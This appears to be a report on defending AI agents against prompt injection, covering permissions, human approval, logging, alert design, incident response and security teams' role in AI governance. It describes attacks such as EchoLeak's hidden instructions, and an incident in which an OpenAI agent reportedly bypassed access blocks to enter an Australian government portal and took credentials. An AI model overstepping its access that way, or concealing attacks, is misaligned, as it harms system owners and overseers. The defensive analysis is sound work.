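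Short-lived credentials limit the damage if a credential is stolen. The software could issue a token that opens one folder and expires after ten minutes, instead of a permanent key to the file store. A thief who obtained the token would have little time to use it. A hijacked agent could still misuse the folder during those ten minutes, so the token's scope matters as much as its lifetime.

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent's code can reach only certain files and network addresses. The security company Sophos describes two examples. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, can run each session's tool calls in a separate container, but users have to turn this on, and its documentation warns that it is "not a perfect security boundary". A tool called nono uses the operating system's kernel to enforce a list of permitted resources from the moment an agent starts, so the model can't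 override these limits, whatever text it reads. It also keeps credentials out of the agent's memory.

Sandboxes don't protect data that the agent legitimately receives. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss an agent that queries a company database and runs Python code to draw charts. A sandbox can stop the code from damaging other systems or contacting an unknown server, but confidential figures can still appear in the chart.

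An allow list of tools removes capabilities that a task doesn't need. An assistant that only summarises mail doesn't need a "send message" tool, and removing it works better than telling the model not to use it. But it is hard to know in advance what a task will require. One automated method has a model choose the tools at the start and disables the others. Li and colleagues found that this method reduced the share of AgentDyn tasks that GPT-4o completed from 53.3% to 8.3%, because it removed tools that became necessary later.

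Network allow lists do the same for destinations, though EchoLeak and ForcedLeak showed their limits, and OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is stricter still.

Operators can also make actions reversible. The assistant can move messages to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them, save changes as new versions, and schedule a payment for the next day so that someone has time to cancel it. Some mistakes are then easy enough to undo that the assistant can act without asking. Data theft can't be undone this way, so sending files outside the company needs stricter checks than most internal changes.

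### Asking a person

Nearly all of these designs rely on human approval for cases that rules can't decide. This can work well when the requests are rare and clear. In Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, only 6% of the proposed rule changes needed approval, and no attack succeeded when a person reviewed these changes and the initial rules. But a reviewer in a security test presumably reads more carefully than a busy office worker.

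People who see many harmless requests tend to stop reading them. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's Claude Code study, for example, let a clearly dangerous command through. Meta lists blind confirmation as a way an agent can fail while complying with the Rule of Two.

Careful reading doesn't always help either. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that most people can't judge a shell command, and that an attacker can make a dangerous one look harmless. A worker at a desktop computer can check an email draft fairly easily, but someone using a smartwatch or listening to the draft may struggle. Nobody can see data hidden in characters that the screen doesn't display. In the May 7 example, reading the whole draft didn't reveal the leak.

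An operator may want to reduce approval requests by letting the assistant email colleagues without asking. This prevents data from going directly to an outsider, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an attacker could have the assistant ask a colleague to ignore a security alert or approve a sensitive change. The colleague would have good reason to trust the message because it came from the worker's account.

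It seems better to reduce approval requests by having software check what it can and asking the worker only about the rest. For "send Bob the file he asked for", the software could confirm Bob's address and his right to read the file, then ask the worker, "Send *March budget* to Bob?" The software should generate this question from the tool call, not from the model's description of it, because a hijacked model could describe the action falsely. The software could also show that the file name came from Bob's email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this kind of data tracking to make human checks more effective.

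### Do useful agents need all three?

One objection to the trifecta and the Rule of Two is that they restrict combinations of capabilities that the most useful agents need. Workers want an email assistant because it can read messages from strangers, look things up in private files and reply. Meta accepts that some popular uses won't fit its rule, such as agents that run in the background when nobody is available to approve their actions.

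The objection is stronger for a whole product than for a single task. Over a day the assistant needs all three properties, but it can summarise the morning's mail without sending anything, and reply to Bob without being able to email anyone else. An operator can keep much of the product's usefulness by granting permissions for each task and removing them afterwards. CaMeL and Progent do a version of this automatically.

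Sticking to an initial plan works less well when the agent discovers what it needs along the way. An agent buying office supplies may reach a checkout page with an instruction to log in first, then have to fetch a code from the inbox. The instruction on the page is untrusted but correct. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this kind of replanning, so a defence can score well there by sticking to its first plan. Every AgentDyn task requires replanning, and CaMeL completed none of them with any of the models they tested.

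That result casts doubt on Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' view that an email assistant loses little by using fixed plans, at least for assistants that also shop and manage code. But AgentDyn's tasks are deliberately the kind that is hardest for CaMeL. The test may also have understated what CaMeL can do, because Li and colleagues told the agents to finish every task without asking for confirmation, which ruled out the usual way of handling uncertain cases. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own AgentDyn tests because it needs extensive policies for each part of the benchmark.

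Li and colleagues think training models to resist injections may be more practical. SecAlign, the version of Llama trained for this purpose, completed 55.0% of AgentDyn's tasks, and fixed attacks against it succeeded 9.0% of the time. But Narisetty and colleagues report that adaptive attacks had earlier succeeded against SecAlign 96% of the time.

Strict designs seem to reduce task completion less as models improve. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL and the extra restrictions of Multi-CaMeL together lowered the completion rate by 24.8 percentage points on average, but by only about 14 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. FIDES also did better with a reasoning model than with GPT-4o. Part of the loss comes from models writing faulty plans or misusing variables, and better models make fewer such mistakes. But even a better model can't complete tasks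 that require the agent to act on untrusted content, because the policy is meant to block them.

For those tasks, the operator has to decide how much harm a wrong action could do. If an email asks for a meeting, the assistant can add it to the calendar unsupervised, since the worker can delete the entry. If the email asks to change a supplier's bank details, a person should confirm the change by phoning the supplier on a number the company already has.

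## What should be logged and monitored, and what happens when an attack succeeds?

Restricted permissions and approval checks reduce the harm an attack can do, but a company still has to find out when one succeeds. It can't rely on the assistant to report the attack. In EchoLeak, for example, the attacker planted instructions for Copilot not to mention the attacker's email. The company therefore needs its own record of what the assistant read and did.

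### What a useful record contains

Suppose a customer complains that a stranger has a copy of their contract, and an investigator suspects the email assistant.

| What to record | What the investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The full input and output of each model call | What the worker asked and what the assistant answered |
| Emails, files and web pages retrieved, and memory read or written | Whose text was in the context, and which confidential files were there with it |
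| Tool calls, with their arguments and results | Where the contract went, and whether the call succeeded |
| The account and permissions used, and the person the agent was acting for | Why the software allowed the call |
| The versions of the model, system prompt and tool descriptions | Whether a recent change made the attack possible |

David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including all of the model's inputs and outputs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also recommend recording an agent's internal reasoning and any change to its identity or privileges. Tool call arguments are easy to leave out, but an entry showing only that the assistant used "send message" is of little help without the recipient and the attachment.

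The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body for leading AI developers, identifies the harness (the software around the model) as a natural place to log because the agent's actions pass through it. But some effects happen outside the harness. In EchoLeak, the data left when the employee's own software loaded an image, so a log of tool calls would not have shown the theft. An investigator would also have needed the text of the assistant's answer or a record of network traffic.

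An agent that can edit its own log can destroy evidence of an attack. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs security updates and has broad write access. When a malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, the agent does both. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete a log.

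### Why agent logs are hard to use

Agent logs are very large, partly because the software sends the whole context to the model again at every step. If the context starts with c tokens and each step adds a tokens, a complete log of the inputs over n steps contains

nc + a × n(n − 1)/2

tokens. To take an invented example, an agent that starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 at each of 50 steps produces a log of 2.95 million tokens, of which only 108,000 are distinct. Storing each piece once and recording which steps included it would make the log about 27 times smaller. It would still be as long as a novel, for one task.

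Delegation makes an incident harder to investigate. An agent may hand part of a task to another agent, which hands part of that to a third, and each may keep a separate log. If a wrong payment results, the investigator has to join the logs to find out which agent introduced the mistake. This is much easier if every log entry carries an identifier for the original request. Rerunning the task may not reveal the mistake, because a model can act differently on an identical prompt.

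Individual log entries can also look normal. The agencies give the example of a procurement agent with access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, then gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The agent's account has permission for these actions, so the audit logs "appear legitimate and delay detection". To detect the attack, an investigator has to connect the payment with the text the agent read just before it.

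### A new store of confidential data

A full log contains the emails the assistant read, the files it retrieved, and any password a worker pasted into the chat. It can undo access controls, since someone barred from the salary file may be able to read it in the log of a finance director's conversation. The log would also be more convenient for an attacker than the mailbox, because the assistant has already picked out the useful parts. The Frontier Model Forum lists monitoring agents without compromising users' privacy as an open research problem.

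A company can reduce the risk of its logs exposing sensitive data by removing passwords and keys before storing anything, restricting who can read the logs, and recording each time someone reads them. It can also store a reference to a retrieved document instead of a copy, but the reference must identify the exact version because an attacker may edit a shared document after the attack.

Deleting logs early protects privacy but makes late discoveries hard to investigate. OpenAI took almost two months to find the June 2026 breach described below, so a company that deleted everything after 30 days would have had no logs of the breach left to examine. One compromise is to delete the full text after a few weeks and keep the list of tool calls, accounts and document references for a year or more. The list would usually show what an agent had opened and contacted, though not why it acted.

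### Signals worth an alert

An attacker seldom knows exactly which tools an assistant has or what its account can access. Early attempts may therefore make the assistant call a tool that doesn't exist, request a forbidden folder or write to an address outside the approved list. David C thinks attackers will probably have to refine their attacks by trial and error like this, so a company that investigates failed tool calls could catch an attack early.

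Ordinary work also produces failures, such as expired credentials and misspelled file names, so several refused requests in conversations that all included email from the same stranger are much more suspicious than a single refusal. This signal is probably most useful for agents that a company has built for itself. An attacker who can buy the same product can test the attack on their own account, and the victim's log will then show only the finished version.

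The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also suggest comparing what an agent said it would do with what it did, and its current objective with the approved one. They suggest watching for changes in privileges, unusual tool use and a sudden drop in performance, which may mean that a component has been compromised. They recommend giving priority to cases where a safeguard blocked an action or a human reviewer rejected one. A worker who declines to send a strange draft has noticed something wrong, but the security team won't find out if the software just deletes the draft.

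The agencies recommend rules that automatically pause an agent or restrict its permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For example, a rule could let an assistant keep summarising mail but stop it from sending any until someone has reviewed the case.

### Five thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a company's assistants handle one million requests a day, ten of which contain an attack, and its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests. On an average day, the detector will catch nine or ten attacks and raise about 5,000 false alarms. If each alert takes three minutes to check, checking them all will take about 250 hours a day, which would occupy about 31 people on eight-hour shifts.

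In general, if π is the share of requests that are malicious, d the share of attacks detected and f the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Here, 0.19% of alerts are real, or about one in 530. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change this, because it would add only one real alert every two days. For half of the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in 200 to about one in 105,000. Analysts who see hundreds of false alarms for each real attack are likely to start closing alerts without reading them, much as users click through approval requests.

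The company can instead look for risky actions. Suppose 2,000 of the million requests lead an assistant to try something that could do serious harm, such as sending a file to an address the company has never dealt with. Six of the ten attacks had no effect on the model, so only four are in this group. The table compares the results, including a case where the detector makes ten times as many mistakes on risky actions, since legitimate ones may look suspicious too.

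| What the detector checks | Requests checked | False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Attacks caught a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text of every request | 1,000,000 | 0.5% | About 5,000 | 9.5 of 10 |
| Risky actions | 2,000 | 0.5% | About 10 | 3.8 of 4 |
| Risky actions, with a worse detector | 2,000 | 5% | About 100 | 3.8 of 4 |

Even with the worse detector, one person could check 100 alerts in a day, and about one in 27 would be real. The improvement comes from leaving out 998,000 requests that couldn't have done much damage, not from a better detector.

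This approach provides less early warning, because nobody is alerted to the six attacks that the model ignored. It also misses attacks that need no risky action, such as one that falsifies a summary. The company can still score all incoming text and log the scores. If an alert on an action identifies a hostile sender, an investigator can then search for everything else that sender wrote. All automated monitors miss some harmful behaviour, so a company also needs people to review a sample of agent activity that raised no alert.

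### Responding to a successful attack

When an alert turns out to be real, the company has to contain the damage, find out how far it spread and get the product working safely again. The agencies recommend writing and testing a procedure for this in advance, including deciding who has the authority to shut the system down. For the email assistant, the procedure might go as follows.

**Staff should stop the agent.** Closing the worker's chat window may not be enough, because the agent could have scheduled tasks or handed work to other agents. Staff should also save copies of the agent's logs and memory before later steps change them.

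After a successful attack, the security team should revoke the credentials for the assistant's own account, any tokens it passed to other agents, and any key or password that appeared in its context.

To trace what the assistant read and sent, the investigator starts with the planted email and finds every session that had it in context. Those sessions may have written files, messages or memory entries, so the investigator then finds every session that read any of these, and repeats the search until it turns up nothing new. Through the assistant, the attacker could have obtained at most the confidential documents in all these sessions. Outgoing messages, web requests and image addresses help show how much was actually sent out.

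The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can keep acting on corrupt information long after the original source is gone. Staff therefore have to remove the memory entries traced to the attack, along with any copies in shared files or other agents. If the log doesn't show where each entry came from, the safest choice is to restore a version of the memory saved before the attack.

The company rolls back the attack's effects by restoring changed files and canceling payments that haven't gone through. If a recent change to the prompt or tools let the attack succeed, the company also returns them to an earlier version.

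After a successful attack, the company may need to notify customers whose data leaked, regulators, the model's supplier and the owner of any outside system that the agent touched. The first notice will often be incomplete, so the company should make clear what it hasn't yet established.

After a repair, staff retest the product by replaying the attack many times with varied wording, because one failed attempt is weak evidence that the repair worked.

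Much of this resembles the response to an ordinary breach. The largest difference is that there may be no patch. If an attacker gets in through a flaw in a web server, the owner can close that route by installing a corrected version. After a prompt injection, the company can block the email that caused it, but the model will still be vulnerable to other wordings of the attack.

Suppliers can often fix the software around the model, as Microsoft did after EchoLeak and Salesforce did after ForcedLeak, but new attacks on both companies' products followed. So before restarting an assistant, its operator should usually remove the part of the lethal trifecta that the assistant needs least. If it needs all three, the operator has to accept the remaining risk or withdraw the assistant.

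The investigation also differs because there may be no malicious program to find, only a sentence in an email and a series of permitted actions. The agent may give a false explanation of what it did, so the agencies recommend checking agents' reports against system logs and more than one independent monitor.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. This was agent misbehaviour, not prompt injection, but it shows how long detection and notification can take.

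OpenAI had asked an experimental internal model, which lacked the full safeguards of its public products, to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the model had difficulty finding the figures and took actions the company hadn't authorised. The model got into non-public parts of the portal, ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, but it didn't access individual patients' records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the information as "not particularly sensitive" (*OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, AsiaOne, 2026).

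Documents tabled in parliament in November provide most of the timeline, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in Australian time.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI has documented the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
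| September 11 | Security staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
| September 15 | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| September 24 | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, speaks publicly about it | 97 |

The longest delay was in detection. OpenAI found the breach only because a different incident in July, involving the AI company Hugging Face, led it to review billions of old training and evaluation runs. At that scale, even one false alarm per million runs would produce thousands of alerts. But this run contained several of the signals described above. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, and the AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* entry says the agent reportedly bypassed repeated access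 blocks. An alert on repeated access refusals followed by commands on somebody else's server might have caught the breach the same day.

Services Australia didn't notice the intrusion either, and Albanese said an inquiry would examine why Australian security agencies had missed it. Some of OpenAI's other activity would have been harder to spot. In New South Wales, a model used a public crime-mapping tool that supplies the credentials for requests, and in Victoria, agents used an access key that someone had left exposed. Such requests can look authorised to the systems receiving them.

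OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). He accepted that they should have gone directly to government officials. Emailing a public inbox is a reasonable way to report a flaw somebody has noticed, but OpenAI's own model had already exploited this one. A phone call to the agency's security chief would have avoided the day and a half that the email sat in the inbox.

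The email was also wrong about credentials. It said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed any, but the company's public statement on September 28 listed them among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might have left stolen passwords in use for more than two weeks. Anyone who receives a notice like this should replace every credential the affected system held, without waiting for the other party to finish investigating. According to AsiaOne, the government wasn't confident that it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing on September 22.

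Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI has apologised and acknowledged that it should have done more to notify the government promptly. Kwon said the company would now report such incidents immediately. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that in October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, two of which it had rated critical, and that it had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened.

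OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) calls the breach "a new kind of cyber incident", which is only partly true. Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, said when discussing AI companies' calls for regulation that existing cybersecurity frameworks already apply to much of what these companies do, and that the companies may have largely ignored them. Services Australia's immediate problem was an ordinary flaw in a web service, and it closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. OpenAI had no single flaw to correct in its model. It added network restrictions and more monitoring to its research systems, along with what Kwon called an "immediate intervention" system for agents found to be capable of unauthorised actions.

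## Why should security teams have a place in AI governance?

A company that deploys an AI assistant has to decide what the assistant may read and do, and who can switch it off. These decisions are part of AI governance, the rules, roles and decisions by which an organisation chooses, approves, oversees and withdraws AI systems. Many security agencies and practitioners want the security team to help make these decisions. This team protects the organisation's systems and data, and is usually led by a chief information security officer (CISO).

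The argument for including security teams in AI governance has four premises. No control fully removes the risk of prompt injection, so someone has to decide whether to accept what remains. Security teams already run many of the controls that limit the damage. Permissions and models keep changing after launch, so a single review isn't enough. Attackers adapt, and security staff are trained to expect that. All four premises are at least partly true, but they make a much stronger case for giving security teams a say than for putting them in charge.

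### Somebody has to accept the remaining risk

Launching an assistant means accepting a risk if attackers can sometimes hijack it whatever its operator does. David C writes that security teams and the people who own the risk both need to know that no product or appliance can fully remove it. Test results support this claim for assistants that read strangers' text and can act on it. In the Gray Swan contest, for example, attackers succeeded against all 13 models. The risk matters much less for a chatbot that answers questions from a public manual and has no tools, because an attacker would gain little by hijacking it.

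The premise also doesn't settle who should accept the risk. Suppose a finance department wants an agent to pay suppliers. The security team can estimate what an attacker could do with the agent, but it can't easily judge what the saved work is worth. It would also take some of the blame for a theft and get little credit for the savings, so it may refuse too often. The finance director has the opposite incentive. It seems best for the director to accept the risk, but only after hearing from someone who can explain what a hijacked agent could do.

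Many companies haven't settled who is responsible for AI failures. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors, security staff and similar specialists, asked more than 3,400 people who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm or a serious error. The most common answer was the board or executives (28%), followed by the chief information or technology officer (18%) and the chief information security officer (13%). Another 20% didn't know.

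### Security teams already run many of the controls

Limits on what an agent can access and do tend to hold up better under attack than filters. Gu, a chief information security officer (CISO) at the healthcare company Haleon, lists access management, data loss prevention, logging and incident response among the controls that are close to a CISO's work. Gu gives the example of a company that approves an AI tool for internal productivity but not for customer complaints or health information. If that restriction exists only in a policy document, staff can quietly use the tool for anything. A privacy team can write the restriction but needs security and technology staff to enforce it.

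However, organisations that run these controls for people and ordinary software may not have extended them to AI. Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* reports that 78% of organisations lack policies for creating AI identities, such as the accounts that agents use to log in. Oasis Security, which sells identity security software, commissioned the survey. In ISACA's poll, 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Some were auditors or privacy staff who might have no reason to know, so the figure probably overstates the problem.

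Security teams also don't run every useful control. Developers choose whether an agent follows a fixed plan, and the supplier decides how to train the model. A security team that joins after the design is finished can restrict the agent's account but can't do much about its architecture. Late involvement seems common. According to *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, generative AI entered companies faster than most security teams expected and left them "responsible for decisions they didn't make".

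### Approvals go out of date

The procurement agent whose logs looked legitimate during an attack also shows how an approval can go out of date. In this invented scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, the company gives the agent broad access to reduce friction and reviews its permissions only at launch. Over time, other agents come to rely on its outputs and trust its actions. When an attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, the attacker gains all of that access without triggering an alert.

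A careful review at launch might have caught the excessive access, but it couldn't have caught the other agents' growing reliance on this one or the compromise of the tool, because both happened later.

Software can make the same mistake as the company's reviewers. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer support agent uses an outside scheduling component that received broad access at start-up, and the system stores that permission decision. After an attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on the stored decision and can call account functions that should need a fresh check each time. The attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

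These are illustrations and not real incidents, but real products do change, as Fable 5's safeguards did several times within months. Even rare changes add up. Suppose an agent depends on ten components, such as its model, tools and data sources, and each has an independent 1% chance per month of changing in a way that affects security. The chance that at least one does so within a year is

1 − 0.99¹²⁰,

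or about 70%.

Somebody therefore has to repeat the review. Internal auditors or the product's own engineers could do it, but the security team has the advantage of often seeing new accounts, permissions and network connections as they appear. A committee that meets every three months knows only what people report to it.

### Attackers adapt

Security testers have to assume that somebody will look for whatever a review missed, while a lawyer reviewing a product can usually assume that nobody will redesign it to defeat the review. The testers' habit is valuable for AI because several published defences stopped nearly all the attacks in their designers' tests but failed against attackers who could revise their methods.

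Many security teams haven't yet tested their own AI systems. IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* (2026) reports that 66% of 113 CISOs had a dedicated AI policy, but 71% hadn't tested their AI systems. With so small a sample, the true share could easily be eight percentage points higher or lower, though CISOs have little reason to exaggerate their own neglect. *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, coincidentally, 71% of organisations have not run AI incident response exercises. A security team that has never attacked the company's assistant can give a governance committee only general warnings, because it doesn't know what an attack would do.

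### The agencies' case for integration

In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies argue that organisations should handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks instead of treating it as "a separate or standalone discipline". The agencies come from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US.

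The agencies' main reason is that AI systems are IT systems. They run on software and hardware, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats as other IT. Information also flows constantly between AI and non-AI systems, which makes it hard to isolate the AI risks. A company that manages AI and other IT risks together can use principles it already knows, such as defence in depth (several overlapping controls, in case one fails). The agencies consider this approach especially important for AI agents, whose autonomy can make a conventional weakness more serious.

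Known product flaws fit this view. In EchoLeak, data left Copilot through an ordinary image request, and in ForcedLeak, data could leave through a web domain whose registration had expired. A separate AI team focused on the model could have missed both.

The agencies accept that existing methods need changes because governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents, security tools for agents have gaps and the relevant standards are immature. For example, a company may give an accountant wide access partly because the accountant would question a strange request and could lose their job for abusing the access, but neither reason applies to an agent with the same permissions.

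Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) warns that many organisations treat AI security as an extension of their privacy and governance frameworks and so neglect threats specific to AI. In its survey, 52% of respondents named data exposure as their top security concern, compared with 12% for model tampering and 10% for data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from). These figures are weak evidence of neglect, because many demonstrated prompt injections aim to steal data, and a company that rents its model from a supplier could sensibly rank data exposure first.

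The agencies' argument is also limited to AI security, so it doesn't imply that a CISO should run all of AI governance. In their guidance, the agencies tell organisations to define who owns the risk of an agent, but let them choose the owner.

### What security teams can't judge

Much of the harm AI can do doesn't involve attackers. For example, suppose a company uses AI to score job applications. A security tester would know to look for hidden text in a CV that tells the model to approve the candidate for interview, an attack David C describes. But the tester probably couldn't determine whether the system unfairly gives women lower scores, or whether the law allows the company to use it.

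The recruitment company Randstad constantly faces AI governance questions because the EU's AI Act treats recruitment systems as high risk. Its joint legal and data protection department runs AI governance, according to the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* from IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals. In *The AI Governance Gap No One's Talking About*, Fleming (2026) writes more generally that AI governance is "a business problem that includes security".

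Technical leaders might also give other experts too little attention. Deloitte surveyed 662 senior technology leaders, and only 11% identified legal, compliance and risk functions as critical to achieving their objectives. OpenAI's staff, for example, treated the Medicare breach as a purely technical matter, and the company was slow to give notice of it.

This is a good reason not to put security teams in charge of all AI governance, but they should still be involved, because an employment lawyer would probably miss the hidden text in the CV.

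Security staff can also be wrong about security. David C says many web specialists mistake prompt injection for a kind of SQL injection. Someone who makes that mistake may buy a filter and tell the governance committee that the problem is solved. The other members would probably believe them, so a confident mistake by the security team could do more harm than the legal team admitting it doesn't know.

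Training can correct this misunderstanding, and other departments need it too. In IAPP's survey, 49% of respondents said that a lack of understanding of AI and its underlying technologies made AI governance harder. The committee still shouldn't simply take the security team's word. It could ask the team to list what the assistant would be able to do if an attacker controlled it. If the team says the assistant could do nothing because it has a filter, the committee needs a second opinion.

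### Vetoes and shadow AI

If the security team can refuse AI projects, some staff may stop asking for its approval. Michael Isensee, KPMG's US cybersecurity leader, describes projects going ahead without CISOs "in the shadows" and making the organisation less secure (KPMG, 2026). Splunk's *The CISO Report* (2026) warns CISOs that the business will adopt AI with or without their direct involvement.

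Slow approval could have the same effect as refusal, because some staff will use a personal account rather than wait. ISACA's *Despite Understaffed Cybersecurity Teams, Fewer Enterprises Are Training Staff for Security Roles* (2025) reports that 55% of cybersecurity teams are understaffed. If staff propose fifteen AI tools a month and the security team can review ten, sixty tools will be awaiting review after a year.

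A security team should use its veto sparingly because vetoes could plausibly increase shadow AI, although neither KPMG nor Splunk offers data showing that they do, and the evidence on banning AI tools is equally thin. *AI Governance Programs* (Bansal, 2026) advises companies to "govern the payroll agent, not the meeting summarizer". The principle is sensible, but it goes a little too far, since a meeting summariser may process plenty of secrets. Standing rules could allow quick approval of tools that only show text to an employee and can't send data to outsiders. The team could then save its refusals for agents that combine private data, untrusted content and outside actions. It will also meet less resistance if it offers an alternative, such as the same agent without its "send message" tool.

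### One owner, or nobody

Fleming argues that a new risk with no clear owner "rolls downhill to the CISO", as cloud security did a decade ago. The CISO then answers for other people's choices. The purchasing department selects an AI tool, a business unit decides how to use it, and both can blame the CISO when something goes wrong. In Splunk's survey, 78% of CISOs were concerned about their own liability for security incidents, up from 56% a year earlier.

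Fleming, whose firm sells help with setting up governance committees, overstates one of Splunk's figures. Fleming writes that 79% of CISOs have roles beyond what their mandates and resources can support, but Splunk's 79% is the share whose role has become significantly more complex. Even without that figure, a CISO who can't stop a purchase shouldn't be the only person accountable for it.

Sharing responsibility can also go wrong if eight people approve an agent and each assumes that somebody else checked its permissions. Bansal, of the auditing firm Schellman, complains that companies assign AI governance to a committee instead of a person, and claims that 54% can't say who owns it. Bansal gives no source or sample for that figure, which is hard to reconcile with Schellman's *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026). That paper reports that most enterprises have a sense of who owns AI risk,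 but few know what happens when it turns into an incident.

Deloitte proposes that each significant use of AI have a business owner, a technical owner and someone who oversees the risk, with one person accountable for the outcome. The CISO helps set the security controls and the conditions for escalating a problem, but doesn't own the result by default. For the agent that pays suppliers, the finance director would be accountable, an engineering manager would run the agent, and the CISO could have the power to pause it. The CISO would still have to answer for a payment that went wrong because the security team had left an old permission in place.

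### Three ways to organise it

Companies can put security in charge of AI governance, give it one seat among several or create a dedicated AI security team.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main danger | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security leads | The people who control accounts and networks can act quickly | They may neglect bias and law, and other departments may disclaim responsibility | Tools whose main risk is attack, such as a coding agent for the company's own engineers |
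| Security holds one seat among several | Each kind of risk reaches somebody who understands it | Decisions are slow, or nobody feels responsible for them | Systems that affect customers, patients or job applicants |
| A dedicated AI security team | Its members have time to learn how models fail and to attack the company's agents | It costs more, and may lose touch with the rest of security | Companies that build many agents or train their own models |

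According to IAPP, Boston Consulting Group uses a version of the shared arrangement. Specialists in engineering, information security, data protection, law and risk assess a project at different points and use the same software to record the safeguards they require. A council of senior executives reviews every high-risk use and oversees the whole process with a chief AI ethics officer.

A place in AI governance does little good unless the security team also has some authority. ISG's *Cybersecurity Study 2026* (2026) finds that security's most common role is co-owner, with joint decision rights over uses of AI. In other companies it is an adviser that offers guidance but can't decide, or a gatekeeper that sets and enforces the rules. An adviser could attend every meeting without changing anything. Bansal suggests testing whether governance is real by looking for a specific occasion when it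 changed a decision, stopped a feature or made someone wait.

Dedicated teams are apparently common too. In an undated Microsoft survey, 45% of respondents had a team for AI security and another 35% planned one. The survey also found that 64% of the teams report to a security decision-maker, and a specialist group inside the security department is compatible with the agencies' advice against a separate discipline. Having such a group doesn't settle who makes the decisions, because it still needs a way to influence the people who choose and buy AI systems.

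For most companies, the best arrangement is probably to give security one of several seats in AI governance, provided that security can pause an agent and each agent has a named business owner. Companies without a CISO may have to give the seat to a security manager who reports to someone else. Only 49% of the organisations in Deloitte's study had a CISO role, even though all had annual revenues of at least $1 billion.

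### Who owns AI governance now

Survey results on who owns AI governance vary widely. A survey by the vendor Acuvity found that CISOs ranked only fourth among those leading AI security, according to Security Magazine.

| Survey | Who answered | Sponsor or publisher | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPP, spring 2024 | More than 670 people in 45 countries and territories | IAPP, with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software | Primary responsibility: privacy 22%, legal and compliance 22%, IT 17%, data governance 10%, ethics and compliance 6%, security 5% |
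| Cloud Security Alliance, summer 2025 | 300 IT and security professionals | Google, which paid for it and helped write the questions | Security leads AI protection in 53% of organisations |
| Splunk, July and August 2025 | 650 CISOs | Splunk, which sells security software | 96% of CISOs are responsible for AI governance and risk management |
| Acuvity, in Security Magazine | Not stated | Acuvity, which sells AI security products | AI security led by chief information officers 29%, chief data officers 17%, infrastructure teams 15%, CISOs 14.5% |

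The 5% and the 96% can both be right. IAPP asked which single function had primary responsibility for AI governance, while a CISO can share responsibility with several colleagues. The samples also differ, since Splunk surveyed only CISOs and IAPP began as an association for privacy professionals, who may be more likely to work where the privacy team leads AI governance. Another IAPP result helps reconcile the figures, as more than half of respondents said security would gain additional responsibility for AI governance, and more than half said the same of privacy, IT, and legal and compliance.

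Security teams therefore seem to share in AI governance often but rarely have primary responsibility for it. They more often lead the narrower job of protecting AI systems, though the Cloud Security Alliance and Acuvity disagree about how much more often. Ashley Casovan, who runs IAPP's AI Governance Center, told AdExchanger that "there isn't a consistent model yet".

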